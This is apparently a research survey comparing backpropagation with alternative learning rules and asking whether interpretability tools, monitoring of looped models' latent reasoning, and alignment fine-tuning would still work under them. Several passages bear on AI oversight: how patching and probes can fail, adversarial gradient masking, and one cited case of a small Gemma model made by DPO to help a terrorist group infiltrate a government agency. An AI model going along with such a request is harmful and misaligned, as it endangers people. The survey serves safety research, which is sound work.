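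Two layers can differ greatly and still have a high CKA score. Suppose one layer has a unit for fur and a unit for wheels, and in a second layer one unit responds to the sum of those two units' activations and another to their difference. CKA is 1, but no single unit in the second layer stands for fur. Features that vary a lot also dominate the score. If each layer has two independent units with variances of 10 and 1, and the layers share only the first, CKA is 10² / (10² + 1²) = 0.99, although half of the features are unrelated. Neither CKA nor RSA measures how later layers use a feature.

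### Five rules on one CIFAR-10 network

Lance and Kieu (2026), in *Biological Plausibility and Representational Alignment of Feedback Alignment in Convolutional Networks*, trained a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 under five rules. Two used sign symmetry, in which each return weight has the same sign as its forward weight, one with fixed random sizes for the return weights and one with equal sizes. Two more used plain feedback alignment, one with random convolutional feedback and one with random dense feedback (connecting everything to everything).

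The table also describes the test images that most excited the channels each network relied on to classify dogs.

| Rule | Accuracy | CKA with backpropagation, first layer | Images that excited the "dog" channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.8% | – | Small white dogs, distinctive fur |
| Sign symmetry, equal sizes | 75.7% | 0.99 | Birds, ships, planes |
| Sign symmetry, random sizes | 74.3% | 0.99 | Small dogs, puppies |
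| Feedback alignment, convolutional | 40.1% | 0.72 | Bright objects, animals, vehicles |
| Feedback alignment, dense | 35.8% | 0.60 | Dark scenes with low contrast |

In the second convolutional layer, both sign-symmetric networks still scored 0.93 or more, and in the fully connected layers they scored between 0.75 and 0.87. The feedback alignment networks fell to 0.06 and 0.09 in the last layer. Their second layer resembled backpropagation's first layer more than its second, which suggests that their second layer learned little beyond what the first already provided.

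The equal-size version of sign symmetry matched backpropagation's accuracy and had a CKA of 0.93 in the layer that Lance and Kieu searched for dog channels, but those channels responded most to birds and vehicles. The two results are compatible because CKA does not depend on which channel carries which information. But the evidence for a real difference is thin, since it comes from three channels per network and nine images per channel, and two backpropagation networks with different starting weights might differ just as much.

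The scores may also be high partly because all five networks used the same random seed. Some of them may have started with identical weights and stayed similar. Training a second backpropagation network with a different seed would have shown how much similarity to expect between two networks that learned by the same rule.

### Rules that learn badly also learn differently

Lance and Kieu conclude that a network's features resemble backpropagation's more closely when its feedback contains more information about the forward weights. But accuracy also rises with that information, from 36 to 76 percent. A network that gets most images wrong has failed to learn features that any good classifier needs, so it will differ from a backpropagation network whatever caused the failure. Feedback alignment's low similarity scores therefore don't show that it would find different features if it learned well.

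To separate the two explanations, researchers could stop backpropagation early, at 40 percent accuracy, and compare that network with the one trained by feedback alignment. They could also study rules that reach high accuracy without copying the forward weights. Weight mirrors and equilibrium propagation are good candidates because both nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet.

In Refinetti's experiment, random feedback steered networks toward particular final weights. This is some evidence that two learning rules can both succeed and still reach different solutions, but the experiment compared only the networks' weights and did not compare their features.

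### Comparisons with brain scans

One might expect a learning rule that resembles the brain's to produce features that resemble the brain's, and in May 2026 there seemed to be evidence for this. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, Leutenegger (2026) trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 separately with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. He then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects.

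Before training, the networks scored about 0.09 to 0.10 for V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eye. Training with backpropagation lowered the score by 0.080, while predictive coding and spike timing lowered it by about 0.04. According to the paper, local rules preserve more of an untrained network's brain-like structure.

#### The correction

In August 2026 Leutenegger withdrew that conclusion because of a fault in the evaluation program. Batch normalisation rescales activities using the current batch's statistics during training, and should switch to stored statistics afterwards. The program never made this switch for the networks trained with predictive coding and spike timing, so it kept rescaling their activities to fit the test pictures. This removed the drift in activity that the study was meant to measure.

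After the repair, predictive coding lowered the V1 score by 0.040, backpropagation by 0.031 and spike timing by 0.018. Predictive coding had gone from doing the least damage to doing more than backpropagation. (The corrected analysis always compares V1 with the first layer, whereas the original used whichever layer matched best, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between the two.)

The corrected ranking is weak evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule, because predictive coding had barely trained the network. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) reports that predictive coding changed the first layer's weights by only about 2 percent of their original size, compared with 29 percent for backpropagation. Predictive coding did not change the third layer's weights at all. The stored normalisation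 statistics probably caused most of the fall in the V1 score, although Leutenegger has not tested this directly.

The same fault affected a companion paper, Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares the networks after training. Fixing it lowered spike timing's V1 score from 0.045 to 0.027 and predictive coding's from 0.039 to 0.012, which moved predictive coding from above backpropagation (0.022) to below it. The paper's main claim was that an untrained network, at 0.053, scored higher than all the trained ones. The fault did not affect the comparison between the untrained network and backpropagation, but later work affected that comparison too.

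#### Image size, normalisation and brightness

The networks learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. When Leutenegger varied the image size, training with backpropagation lowered the V1 score by 0.030 at 224 pixels but did not lower it at 32. Training with predictive coding or feedback alignment still lowered the score at 32 pixels.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's lead at 224 pixels to another choice, whether to subtract each voxel's average response. Voxels are the small blocks into which a brain scan divides the tissue, and each has an average level of response that is much the same for every picture. Subtracting this average reduced the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 ways to analyse the same scans, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured backpropagation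 and 14 were inconclusive.

He also used regression to predict each voxel's response from a network's features. The network trained with backpropagation predicted the responses better than the untrained network and the networks trained with the three biologically motivated rules. In a second set of scans, it did better than the untrained network for all eight people. This result is stronger than the earlier ones because he had fixed the method in advance and the finding held in the second dataset. It also counts against the original idea that backpropagation damages the match to V1.

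None of the networks explains V1 well, however. A regression using only a picture's average brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks, with a correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for backpropagation's features pooled in the same way. V1 scores are therefore weak evidence about how the learning rules differ.

In the lateral occipital complex, an area further along the visual pathway that responds to whole objects, Leutenegger found that networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding and spike timing all scored higher than the untrained network, with no significant differences among the trained networks. Accuracy varied widely, at 75 percent for backpropagation, 57 percent for both predictive coding and spike timing, and 39 percent for feedback alignment, so even a clear difference in brain scores would have been hard to attribute to the learning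 rule alone. These studies provide no good evidence that a more brain-like rule produces more brain-like features.

### Resistance to adversarial images

Another way to look for different features is to see what fools a network. An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. If a network trained by another rule resisted such changes, it might be relying on features closer to those that people use. Several papers report such resistance, but some of it appeared only because the attacks were weak.

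The standard attacks calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and change the input in the direction that raises the loss. In the worked network, this gradient is the hidden error times w1, or −2 × 0.5 = −1, so the attacker lowers the input. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9 raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.605.

Now suppose the network is learning by feedback alignment with a return weight of −0.3, and the attacker's software reuses the training program's backward pass. The hidden error is −0.3 × −1 = +0.3 and the input gradient is +0.15, so the attacker raises the input. At 1.1 the loss has fallen to 0.405, although the attacker wanted it to rise. The network is no harder to fool than before, since an attacker who uses w2 in place of the return weight will succeed. This false resistance is called gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking.

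It is an old problem. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), many proposed defences turned out to depend on it, and a varied set of attacks called AutoAttack became the standard test. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks for warning signs of the problem. One is that black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, do more damage than attacks that use its gradients. Another is that random changes produce adversarial images where gradient-based attacks produce none.

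#### Sign symmetry and other local rules

Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, used sign symmetry to fine-tune image networks already trained with backpropagation. These networks were up to 72 percentage points more accurate under gradient-based attacks than networks fine-tuned with backpropagation, but the advantage disappeared under black-box attacks. In one black-box test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with backpropagation kept 9 percent accuracy, while the three sign-symmetric versions kept 6, 19 and 19 percent. With VGG-16, the backpropagation version kept 22 percent and all three sign-symmetric versions kept 16 percent.

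Berriche and colleagues attribute the resistance to approximate gradients, which hide the exact ones from the attacker. An attacker with the weights can compute the exact gradients by loading the weights into an ordinary backpropagation program, as Lance and Kieu did to find their dog channels. The black-box figures are also imprecise. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/32, which is consistent with each coming from a single batch of 32 images.

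Other results also suggest that sign symmetry gives little protection. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) reports that many networks trained with sign-symmetric rules, like those trained with backpropagation, fell to 0 percent accuracy under stronger gradient attacks. A network that used different rules in different layers was more accurate under these attacks. It was also the most accurate under a black-box attack, at 58.5 percent compared with 55.3 percent for the next best network. However, it also had a different architecture, so the mixture of rules may not be the reason.

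*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes a way to attack spiking networks trained with local rules when their gradients are poor. The attacker makes adversarial images using a second network trained with a global error signal, where the gradients are more useful, and then shows them to the locally trained network. The images fool that network too, which is direct evidence that networks trained in these two ways share some weaknesses.

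The evidence on Hebbian rules is less clear. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, combine competitive Hebbian learning in the hidden layers with trial-and-error changes to the output weights. They report better resistance to adversarial attacks than with backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their rule also leaves many weights at zero, which could give real protection. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, a unit's total input can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the input to a unit with few nonzero weights may be harder to change. This only helps if the remaining weights don't grow to compensate. The results also come from small networks.

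#### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation has the best evidence for real resistance to adversarial attacks. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) tested a network with four convolutional layers against four types of attack at a range of strengths. The table gives the average accuracy across all attack types and strengths. Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds adversarial images to the training data.

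| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, backpropagation | 43% | 33% |
| Vision transformer, backpropagation | 51% | 31% |
| Convolutional, equilibrium propagation | 58% | 44% |
| Convolutional, backpropagation with adversarial training | 61% | 46% |

Networks trained with equilibrium propagation resisted attacks almost as well as adversarially trained networks, without the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training causes. They also did better than the other networks on images with natural faults such as noise, except for changes in contrast. Successful attacks often changed the image in a way that looked meaningful to a person.

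Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient obfuscation in two ways. The network did about as well under AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, as under a purely gradient-based attack. They also varied how long the network settled. If settling had hidden the gradient, longer settling should have made the attacks weaker, but it made them stronger until they levelled off at about 70 steps. These checks make a false result less likely, but they don't rule out a better attack designed for this kind of network.

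The resistance may have little to do with the learning rule. The network trained by equilibrium propagation has feedback connections and settles before producing an output, in testing as well as training, while the backpropagation network it was compared with makes a single forward pass. Mansingh and colleagues attribute the resistance to the feedback connections. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, they would have needed to train the same settling network with backpropagation through time, as Laborieux and colleagues did when comparing accuracies. Settling alone is probably not enough, since Mansingh and colleagues note that deep equilibrium models also settle and are not robust without extra training.

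If the feedback connections do provide the protection, not every network trained by equilibrium propagation would have it. Kerjan's ImageNet network classifies images in a single forward pass, so feedback could not correct a disturbed image at test time.

### Sparse features in forward-forward networks

The forward-forward algorithm makes it easier to tell what causes a difference in representation, because researchers can also use backpropagation to train a network on the forward-forward objective. In 2023 Niccolò Tosato and colleagues found that forward-forward networks represent each class of image by activating only a small group of units. Neuroscientists have seen similar groups, called ensembles, in the sensory areas of the cortex. Networks trained with backpropagation on the standard classification loss usually did not develop this pattern.

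Goodness, the sum of squared activities, may itself encourage the sparsity. Activities of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same total, but their goodness is 9 and 3, so concentrating the same total activity in one unit increases goodness. Tosato's team found that networks trained with backpropagation on the forward-forward objective can also become sparse, so here the objective explains the difference better than the absence of a backward pass does. Most newer forward-forward methods train each layer to classify instead, so their features may not be sparse in the same way.

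## Which interpretability tools would still work

Nearly all interpretability research has studied networks trained with backpropagation. Many interpretability tools use gradients, but they mostly need the gradients of the finished network, which are different from the gradients used to train it. These tools would therefore not necessarily fail on a network that learned by another rule.

In the worked example, feedback alignment sent errors back through a weight of −0.3 instead of w2, and training ended with w1 at −1.5 and w2 at −1.33. The trained network's output changes by w1 × w2, or about 2, per unit of input. Ordinary software can compute this slope from the forward weights, because the trained network is still an ordinary function. The slope would be wrong only if someone reused the backward pass from training. The same mistake can make a network look resistant to adversarial images.

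Lance and Kieu used the trained networks' true gradients to find the dog channels. For all five learning rules, they scored each channel by its average activity times the average gradient of the network's chosen class, ignoring the sign. This is direct evidence that a gradient-based tool can run on networks trained by feedback alignment, though it comes from only one small architecture.

Most mechanistic interpretability also does not depend on how a network was trained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has generally described the mechanisms in trained networks and paid less attention to how those mechanisms form.

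### What each tool needs

Interpretability tools rely on up to five conditions: researchers can read the network's weights and activities, and sometimes set the activities; the finished network is differentiable, so researchers can compute gradients of its output; activity flows one way, from input to output; the weights stay fixed during the study; and training minimised a single loss.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activities. It needs only recorded activities and labels. Probes already work on networks trained by strictly local rules, since the linear classifiers that read SoftHebb's last hidden layer, or the hidden layers of a forward-forward network, are probes for the image's class. A sparse autoencoder also works from recorded activities but doesn't use labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activities as a combination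 of a few features from a large dictionary.

Activation patching copies an activity from a run on one input into a run on another. In the original worked network, an input of 3 gives a hidden activity of 1.5. Copying that value into a run with an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, which shows that the output depends on the input only through the hidden unit. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activities to change the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes such methods as a possible way to strengthen concepts like honesty. Neither tool needs gradients, but both assume that a change affects only what comes after it.

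Gradient attribution scores each input or unit by how much a small change in it would change the output. The method fails for a unit that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, because the unit's slope is zero almost everywhere. Influence functions estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without a particular example, and they are the only tool here whose derivation depends on how the network learned.

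| Tool | What it needs | What could break it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Readable activities, fixed weights | Analog devices with inaccessible voltages; rules that keep learning during use | Classifiers on SoftHebb and forward-forward layers |
| Sparse autoencoders | The same, with many more recordings | The same | Transformers, either trained by backpropagation or random |
| Activation patching | Activities that researchers can set, one-way flow | Equilibrium propagation in networks that settle through feedback | Looped transformers trained by backpropagation |
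| Steering vectors | The same, and fixed weights | The same, and learning during use | None found |
| Gradient attribution | Readable weights, a differentiable network | Spike-timing rules; devices with two-state units or unknown weights | Feedback alignment and sign symmetry on CIFAR-10 |
| Influence functions | One loss that training has minimised | Forward-forward, block-local training, feedback alignment, coupled learning | None found |

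Most of these problems come from the architecture or hardware used with a learning rule. An ordinary digital transformer trained with local losses would still have readable weights, a slope and one-way flow, so every tool in the table except influence functions should work on it. This is an inference from the tools' requirements, since tests cover only part of the table.

Local losses might even make some information easier to find. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained 32-layer transformers to follow a chain of links between numbered nodes, and used probes to find the layer at which each intermediate node became readable. With a loss only at the end, almost all the intermediate nodes became readable from layer 25 onward. With extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24, they became readable from layer 10 or 16. The two set-ups also used different learning rates, and backpropagation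 ran through the whole network in both, so this only suggests what block-local training might do. Researchers could also keep a block-local network's heads after training and use them to read each block's prediction.

### Networks that settle through feedback

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats patching, steering and many other tools as interventions on a set of equations that determine the activities. The equations have exactly one solution if influence runs one way, but with feedback they can have several or none, so the effect of a patch may depend on the initial activities.

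Feedback also lets a patch change earlier units. In Song's bear network, one hidden unit feeds a sound output and a smell output, every weight is 1, and all three units start at 1. Suppose a researcher holds the sound output at 0. In a one-way network, the smell output would stay at 1. If a predictive coding network settles again after the change, the hidden unit moves to 0.5, halfway between the input's prediction of 1 and the sound output's value of 0, and the smell output falls to 0.5 with it. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the sound output drives the smell output.

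This problem affects only networks that settle when they are in use, such as Hopfield networks. Researchers could patch Kerjan's ImageNet network in the usual way, because it settles only during training.

A patch that researchers apply only once may also fade. The looped unit from the predictive-coding transformer receives 1 plus half its own activity and settles at 2. If someone sets it to 5 once, it moves to 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, and after ten steps it is within 0.003 of 2. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves a general version of this for looped language models, which pass their activities through the same layers several times. If each pass multiplies distances by at most L, where L is below 1, then after T passes the distance from the settled state is at most Lᵀ times its starting value. A patch sets a new starting state, so the same bound applies if that state is within the region where the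 condition holds. In a Hopfield network, a larger patch could push the activities into a different valley of the energy, where they would stay.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the starting state of eight looped models trained with backpropagation. Five of the models receive the prompt once and then carry it only in their activities. Noise four times the size of the starting state reduced their output to broken or unrelated text. The other three receive the prompt again on every loop, and noise fifty times the size of the starting state left them largely unaffected. A predictive coding or Hopfield network also has continued access to its input, which is held fixed while the network settles, so a single patch would probably have little lasting effect on it. But the three resistant models had also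 been trained from random starting states, which may explain part of their resistance.

Patching did work in a loop that carries its input. Sesodia and colleagues trained small transformers that apply the same four layers eight times. Each problem listed the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and asked which node lay a given number of steps from a starting node. Partway through, the researchers replaced the activities at the answer's position with those from a problem that had the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three models, patching after the second pass or any later one always produced the other problem's answer. In the third, it did so from the sixth pass onward. An untrained model gave neither answer. When the activities came from a problem with a different ring, patching produced the expected combined answer in only one of five models.

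Researchers can stop a patch from fading by holding it in place, or by adding a steering vector on every trip around the loop, but the loop may then amplify the change. Adding 0.4 to the looped unit at every step moves its settled activity from 2 to 2.8, twice the intended shift. Gradient tools can also be unreliable in loops. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work by Wang and Reid (2026), whose Jacobian-based tool for reading internal states failed at the boundaries between trips in one model and worked for only about two trips in another.

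Probing is easier because probes only read the network's state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when a loop settles, each layer inside it also reaches a fixed state, which may differ between layers. A probe attached to one layer therefore has a stable state to read.

### Fixing internal units in predictive coding

In predictive coding, only errors travel backward, so it is possible to stop a patch from affecting earlier units. In *Predictive Coding beyond Correlations*, Salvatori, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) do this by holding a unit at a chosen value and setting its error to zero. In the bear network, holding the sound output at 0 this way leaves the hidden unit and the smell output at 1. Salvatori and colleagues proved that the method has the same effect as cutting every connection into the unit, provided the network's forward connections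 contain no loops. A Hopfield network has no separate error to set to zero, because each connection carries influence both ways.

If the error is left on, the network infers what probably led to the fixed value as well as what follows from it, whereas with the error off it infers only what follows. Salvatori and colleagues illustrate the difference with education and intelligence. Learning that someone has a high level of education is evidence about their intelligence, but giving a randomly chosen person more education is not.

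Researchers could fix any internal unit and let the network fill in the rest, which could be a real gain for interpretability. If they hold the hidden activity at 1 in the network from the worked example and release both the input and the output, the network settles at an input of 2, which would have produced that activity, and an output of 2, which results from it. If a hidden unit stood for an intention to deceive, the same method might reveal which inputs trigger it.

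Researchers can already search for such inputs in an ordinary network by following the gradient with respect to the input, so predictive coding would only make the search more convenient. Many inputs can also produce the same hidden activity, and the one the network settles on may not resemble any input it would meet in practice.

Salvatori and colleagues tested their method on small artificial causal graphs and on images of digits, where the network had to show how a digit would have looked with a different colour or rotation. The method gave accurate answers, but the researchers had decided in advance what each group of units represented. In a network that has learned its own features, researchers would first have to work out what the units represent, perhaps with probes or a sparse autoencoder. Fixing units to study learned features has not been tested.

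### Rules with no overall loss

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, explain how influence functions work. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. Removing example m then changes the weights by approximately

change in weights = (1/N) H⁻¹ gₘ

where gₘ is the gradient of that example's loss and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Take a model with one weight, whose output is always equal to that weight, and 100 examples with an average target of 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is 2 and H is 1. For an example with a target of 12, the formula gives a change of (2 − 12) / 100 = −0.1. Retraining without that example would change the weight by −0.101.

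The derivation of influence functions requires a unique minimum that training has reached. Bae and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for neural networks, so influence functions are poorly justified even with backpropagation. Other learning rules add further difficulties, to different degrees.

Predictive coding might be the easiest case, because its weight updates follow the gradient of the energy after relaxation, and that energy could replace the loss in the formula. In a forward-forward or block-local network, each layer or block minimises its own loss. Removing an example changes the first block's weights, which changes the activities the second block learns from, and so on. The Hessian of a single loss does not describe these effects. A formula based on all the blocks' losses together might, but it would need its own derivation and tests.

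Feedback alignment has a single output loss, but its weight updates do not follow the slope of that loss. Suppose removing an example raises the target in the worked network from 2 to 2.1, and training continues from weights of −1.5 and −1.33. Backpropagation would reach the new target by changing w1 by about −0.033 and w2 by −0.037. Feedback alignment would change them by −0.011 and −0.057. Both sets of changes produce the same output here, but in a larger network they could lead to different outputs for other inputs. An influence function calculated from the output loss would not account for this difference.

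A method called unrolling avoids the problem by tracing the effect of leaving out an example through every later training step. Bae and colleagues describe it for gradient-based training, where it does not require the network to reach a minimum. It should also work for any rule whose updates are differentiable. For example, under Oja's rule with an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update near w1 = 1 multiplies a small difference in w1 by about 0.8, so about a tenth of the difference remains after ten updates.

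*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that unrolling converges to the influence function when gradient descent ends at a suitable minimum. The proof doesn't justify using influence functions for a learning rule that doesn't descend a loss. Unrolling also requires storing the weights from every training step. Bae and colleagues reduced this to six saved copies in their experiments, but their shortcut uses the Hessian of a loss, so it too would need a new derivation for such a rule. The remaining option, retraining the network without the example, works for every learning rule, but checking a million examples one by one would take a million training runs.

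### Weights that are hidden or keep changing

Nobody may know the exact weights of an analog device of the kind Hinton has in mind for mortal computation, but researchers can still learn about them by measuring how the device responds. Suppose the two resistors in series between 1 volt and 0 volts produce an output of 0.6 volts at the point between them. Injecting a small current of 0.1 at that point raises the voltage by 0.1 divided by the sum of the two conductances, so a rise of 0.05 volts means the sum is 2. The output voltage equals the fraction of that sum contributed by the resistor on the 1-volt side, so that resistor's conductance is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8.

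Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Physical networks become what they learn*, applied this idea to trained resistor networks. Training makes such a network especially easy to disturb in the directions that matter for its task. One network, trained to copy a voltage difference from two input points to two output points, developed a line of poorly conducting resistors between a high-voltage and a low-voltage region. The voltage pattern that was easiest to disturb showed both regions, and the differences along it identified the resistors whose settings mattered most. Finding this pattern requires only random disturbances and voltage measurements, with no knowledge of the task.

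The theory covers small, linear responses, and its simplest version applies to a network that has learned one task. *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024) extends the analysis to more complex tasks. Identifying a concept in a language model would still take much more than measuring which resistors matter. Probes and sparse autoencoders would need recordings of many internal voltages over many inputs, and the extra wiring and conversion to digital signals could reduce the analog device's energy savings.

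An interpretability tool's findings may also go out of date if the network's weights keep changing. Suppose a predictive coding network keeps learning after deployment, and its first weight drifts from 1 to 0.5 while its second drifts from 2 to 4. For an input of 1, the output is still 2, but the hidden activity has fallen from 1 to 0.5. A probe that detects a feature whenever the activity exceeds 0.75 would stop detecting it, although the network behaves as before. Backpropagation would cause a similar problem if engineers kept running it after deployment. Researchers can study a frozen digital copy, but they would have to repeat the work as the original changes.

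### High scores on random networks

A tool may produce sensible-looking results on a new kind of network without finding anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. The feature's interpretability score measured how accurate these judgements were.

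In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models than in the largest. Random models may score well because text is full of simple patterns, and random weights preserve many of them. For example, even an untrained network can have a feature that responds only to the word "river", which is easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

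The features themselves did differ. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something of value in a trained model, not that they find nothing.

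A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised the tool instead of the language model. It kept parts of the autoencoders at or near random values during training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activities.

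These results matter for any claim that interpretability tools carry over to a new learning rule. A score of 0.9 for a sparse autoencoder on a predictive coding network would not by itself show that the autoencoder had found anything the network learned. A basic check is to compare that score with the score on an untrained copy of the network. Sesodia and colleagues used a similar control for probes, subtracting the accuracy of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. A stronger test is to change a feature, check whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts, and confirm that changing random features does not have the same effect.

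## Whether alignment training and safety testing would still work

Alignment training depends more directly on the learning rule than interpretability tools do, because it has to change the network rather than analyse a finished one. Developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This works only if they can choose an objective and the learning rule moves the model's behaviour towards it.

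### What fine-tuning requires

Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes approved responses more likely. Fine-tuning on rewards lets the model write a response, scores it, and makes it more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Fine-tuning on preferences uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people liked one better than the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, describe the most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO). Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and r⁺ and r⁻ its probabilities before this training began. DPO minimises

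loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = κ [ln(p⁺/r⁺) − ln(p⁻/r⁻)]

and κ is a constant that the developer sets. Each pair pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with a strength proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. All these methods therefore need the same thing from a learning rule, the ability to make a given response more or less likely by a controlled amount.

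A new learning rule would inherit any faults in the training objective, which can produce the wrong behaviour even when the rule follows the gradient exactly. Suppose κ is 1 and the preferred and rejected responses both start with a probability of 0.2. If training lowers these to 0.1 and 0.01 respectively, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The remaining 0.29 has gone to other responses. Chen and colleagues show that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. They also cite a small Gemma model that refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency until DPO training made it comply.

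Their own method does some preference training without the gradient of a preference loss. For pairs that the model barely tells apart, it shifts the weights at random and checks whether the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines many of these yes-or-no results into a direction for the update. This improved on existing methods in several families of language models. But the method changes only the output layer of models that have already had ordinary alignment training, so it doesn't show that such a crude signal could align a whole network.

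### How each family of rules could do it

Nudged equilibrium propagation meets the requirement most easily, because the nudge can come from any differentiable cost function. In the worked example, a nudge of 0.01 toward a target of 2 gives weight changes of +1.905 and +0.494. If an output of 2 had earned a reward 0.5 lower than expected, multiplying these changes by −0.5 would give −0.95 and −0.25, moving the output away from 2. The reward only multiplies the changes, so it does not have to be differentiable.

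Clamping suits demonstrations, since the program can hold the output at the approved response. It offers no direct way to train against a response, because the program can't hold an output at "anything but this". Clamping also doesn't let the developer choose a cost function, as Kerjan and colleagues point out.

Feedback alignment can send back any output error, including one from a preference loss. Its random return weights would cause problems when fine-tuning a network trained by backpropagation, because the network's forward weights would not yet match them. Return weights with the same signs as the forward weights avoid most of this problem, and Berriche and colleagues matched backpropagation's accuracy when they used such weights to fine-tune image networks.

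The forward-forward algorithm needs both real and false examples. Preference pairs could supply them, with the preferred response as the real example and the rejected response as the false one. But the layers learn to tell real examples only from the false ones they see. When cross-entropy training makes one response more likely, the others must become less likely in total, because the probabilities sum to 1. Forward-forward training doesn't automatically discourage a kind of harmful response that nobody included, so developers would have to write or generate examples of everything they wanted to prevent.

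Layers can learn from rewards instead of false examples. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (Wu and Ren, 2025) uses a layer's goodness as an estimate of future reward. It builds on *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024), in which every layer makes its own estimate and learns from its own error. In Wu and Ren's version, the estimate is the standard deviation of a layer's activities when it is given a situation and a possible action. For example, activities of 1, 2 and 3 give an estimate of 0.82. Suppose the action earns a reward of 0.3 and the best next action has an estimated value of 1.0, which is discounted by 10 percent because it comes later. The estimate should have been 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the layer changes its weights to raise its estimate.

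This method beat earlier local methods on miniature Atari games and simulated robots, and beat algorithms trained by backpropagation on most of these tasks. But it still passes gradients within each layer's own small circuit, and the tasks are far simpler than writing text, where plain forward-forward training did badly.

Plain Hebbian learning fails the requirement because its formula has no term that a developer could set to make a response less likely. A reward signal added as a third factor can set the direction of the weight changes, but it has all the limits of sending one number to the whole network. Developers could instead leave the Hebbian layers unchanged and train only an output layer on top. That would change how the model uses its features, but it could not remove a feature or create a missing one.

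### Switching rules for fine-tuning

A model can switch learning rules during training. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Cardoni and Leroux, 2025) trained image networks with backpropagation, then used predictive coding to adapt them to images turned upside down, tilted or covered in noise. The switch works because, once trained, a predictive coding network gives the same answers as an ordinary network with the same weights.

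A five-layer network adapted to upside-down CIFAR-10 images reached 87.7 percent accuracy with predictive coding and 87.2 percent with backpropagation. Training from scratch on the same images gave 86.5 percent with predictive coding and 88.2 percent with backpropagation. These are the best scores within 350 seconds of training. Predictive coding did worse in deeper networks, as it usually does.

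Each pass through the images took 4.3 seconds with predictive coding and 9.5 seconds with backpropagation, even though relaxation normally makes predictive coding slower on a graphics processor. Cardoni and Leroux ran the two rules in different software libraries, which may explain part of the difference.

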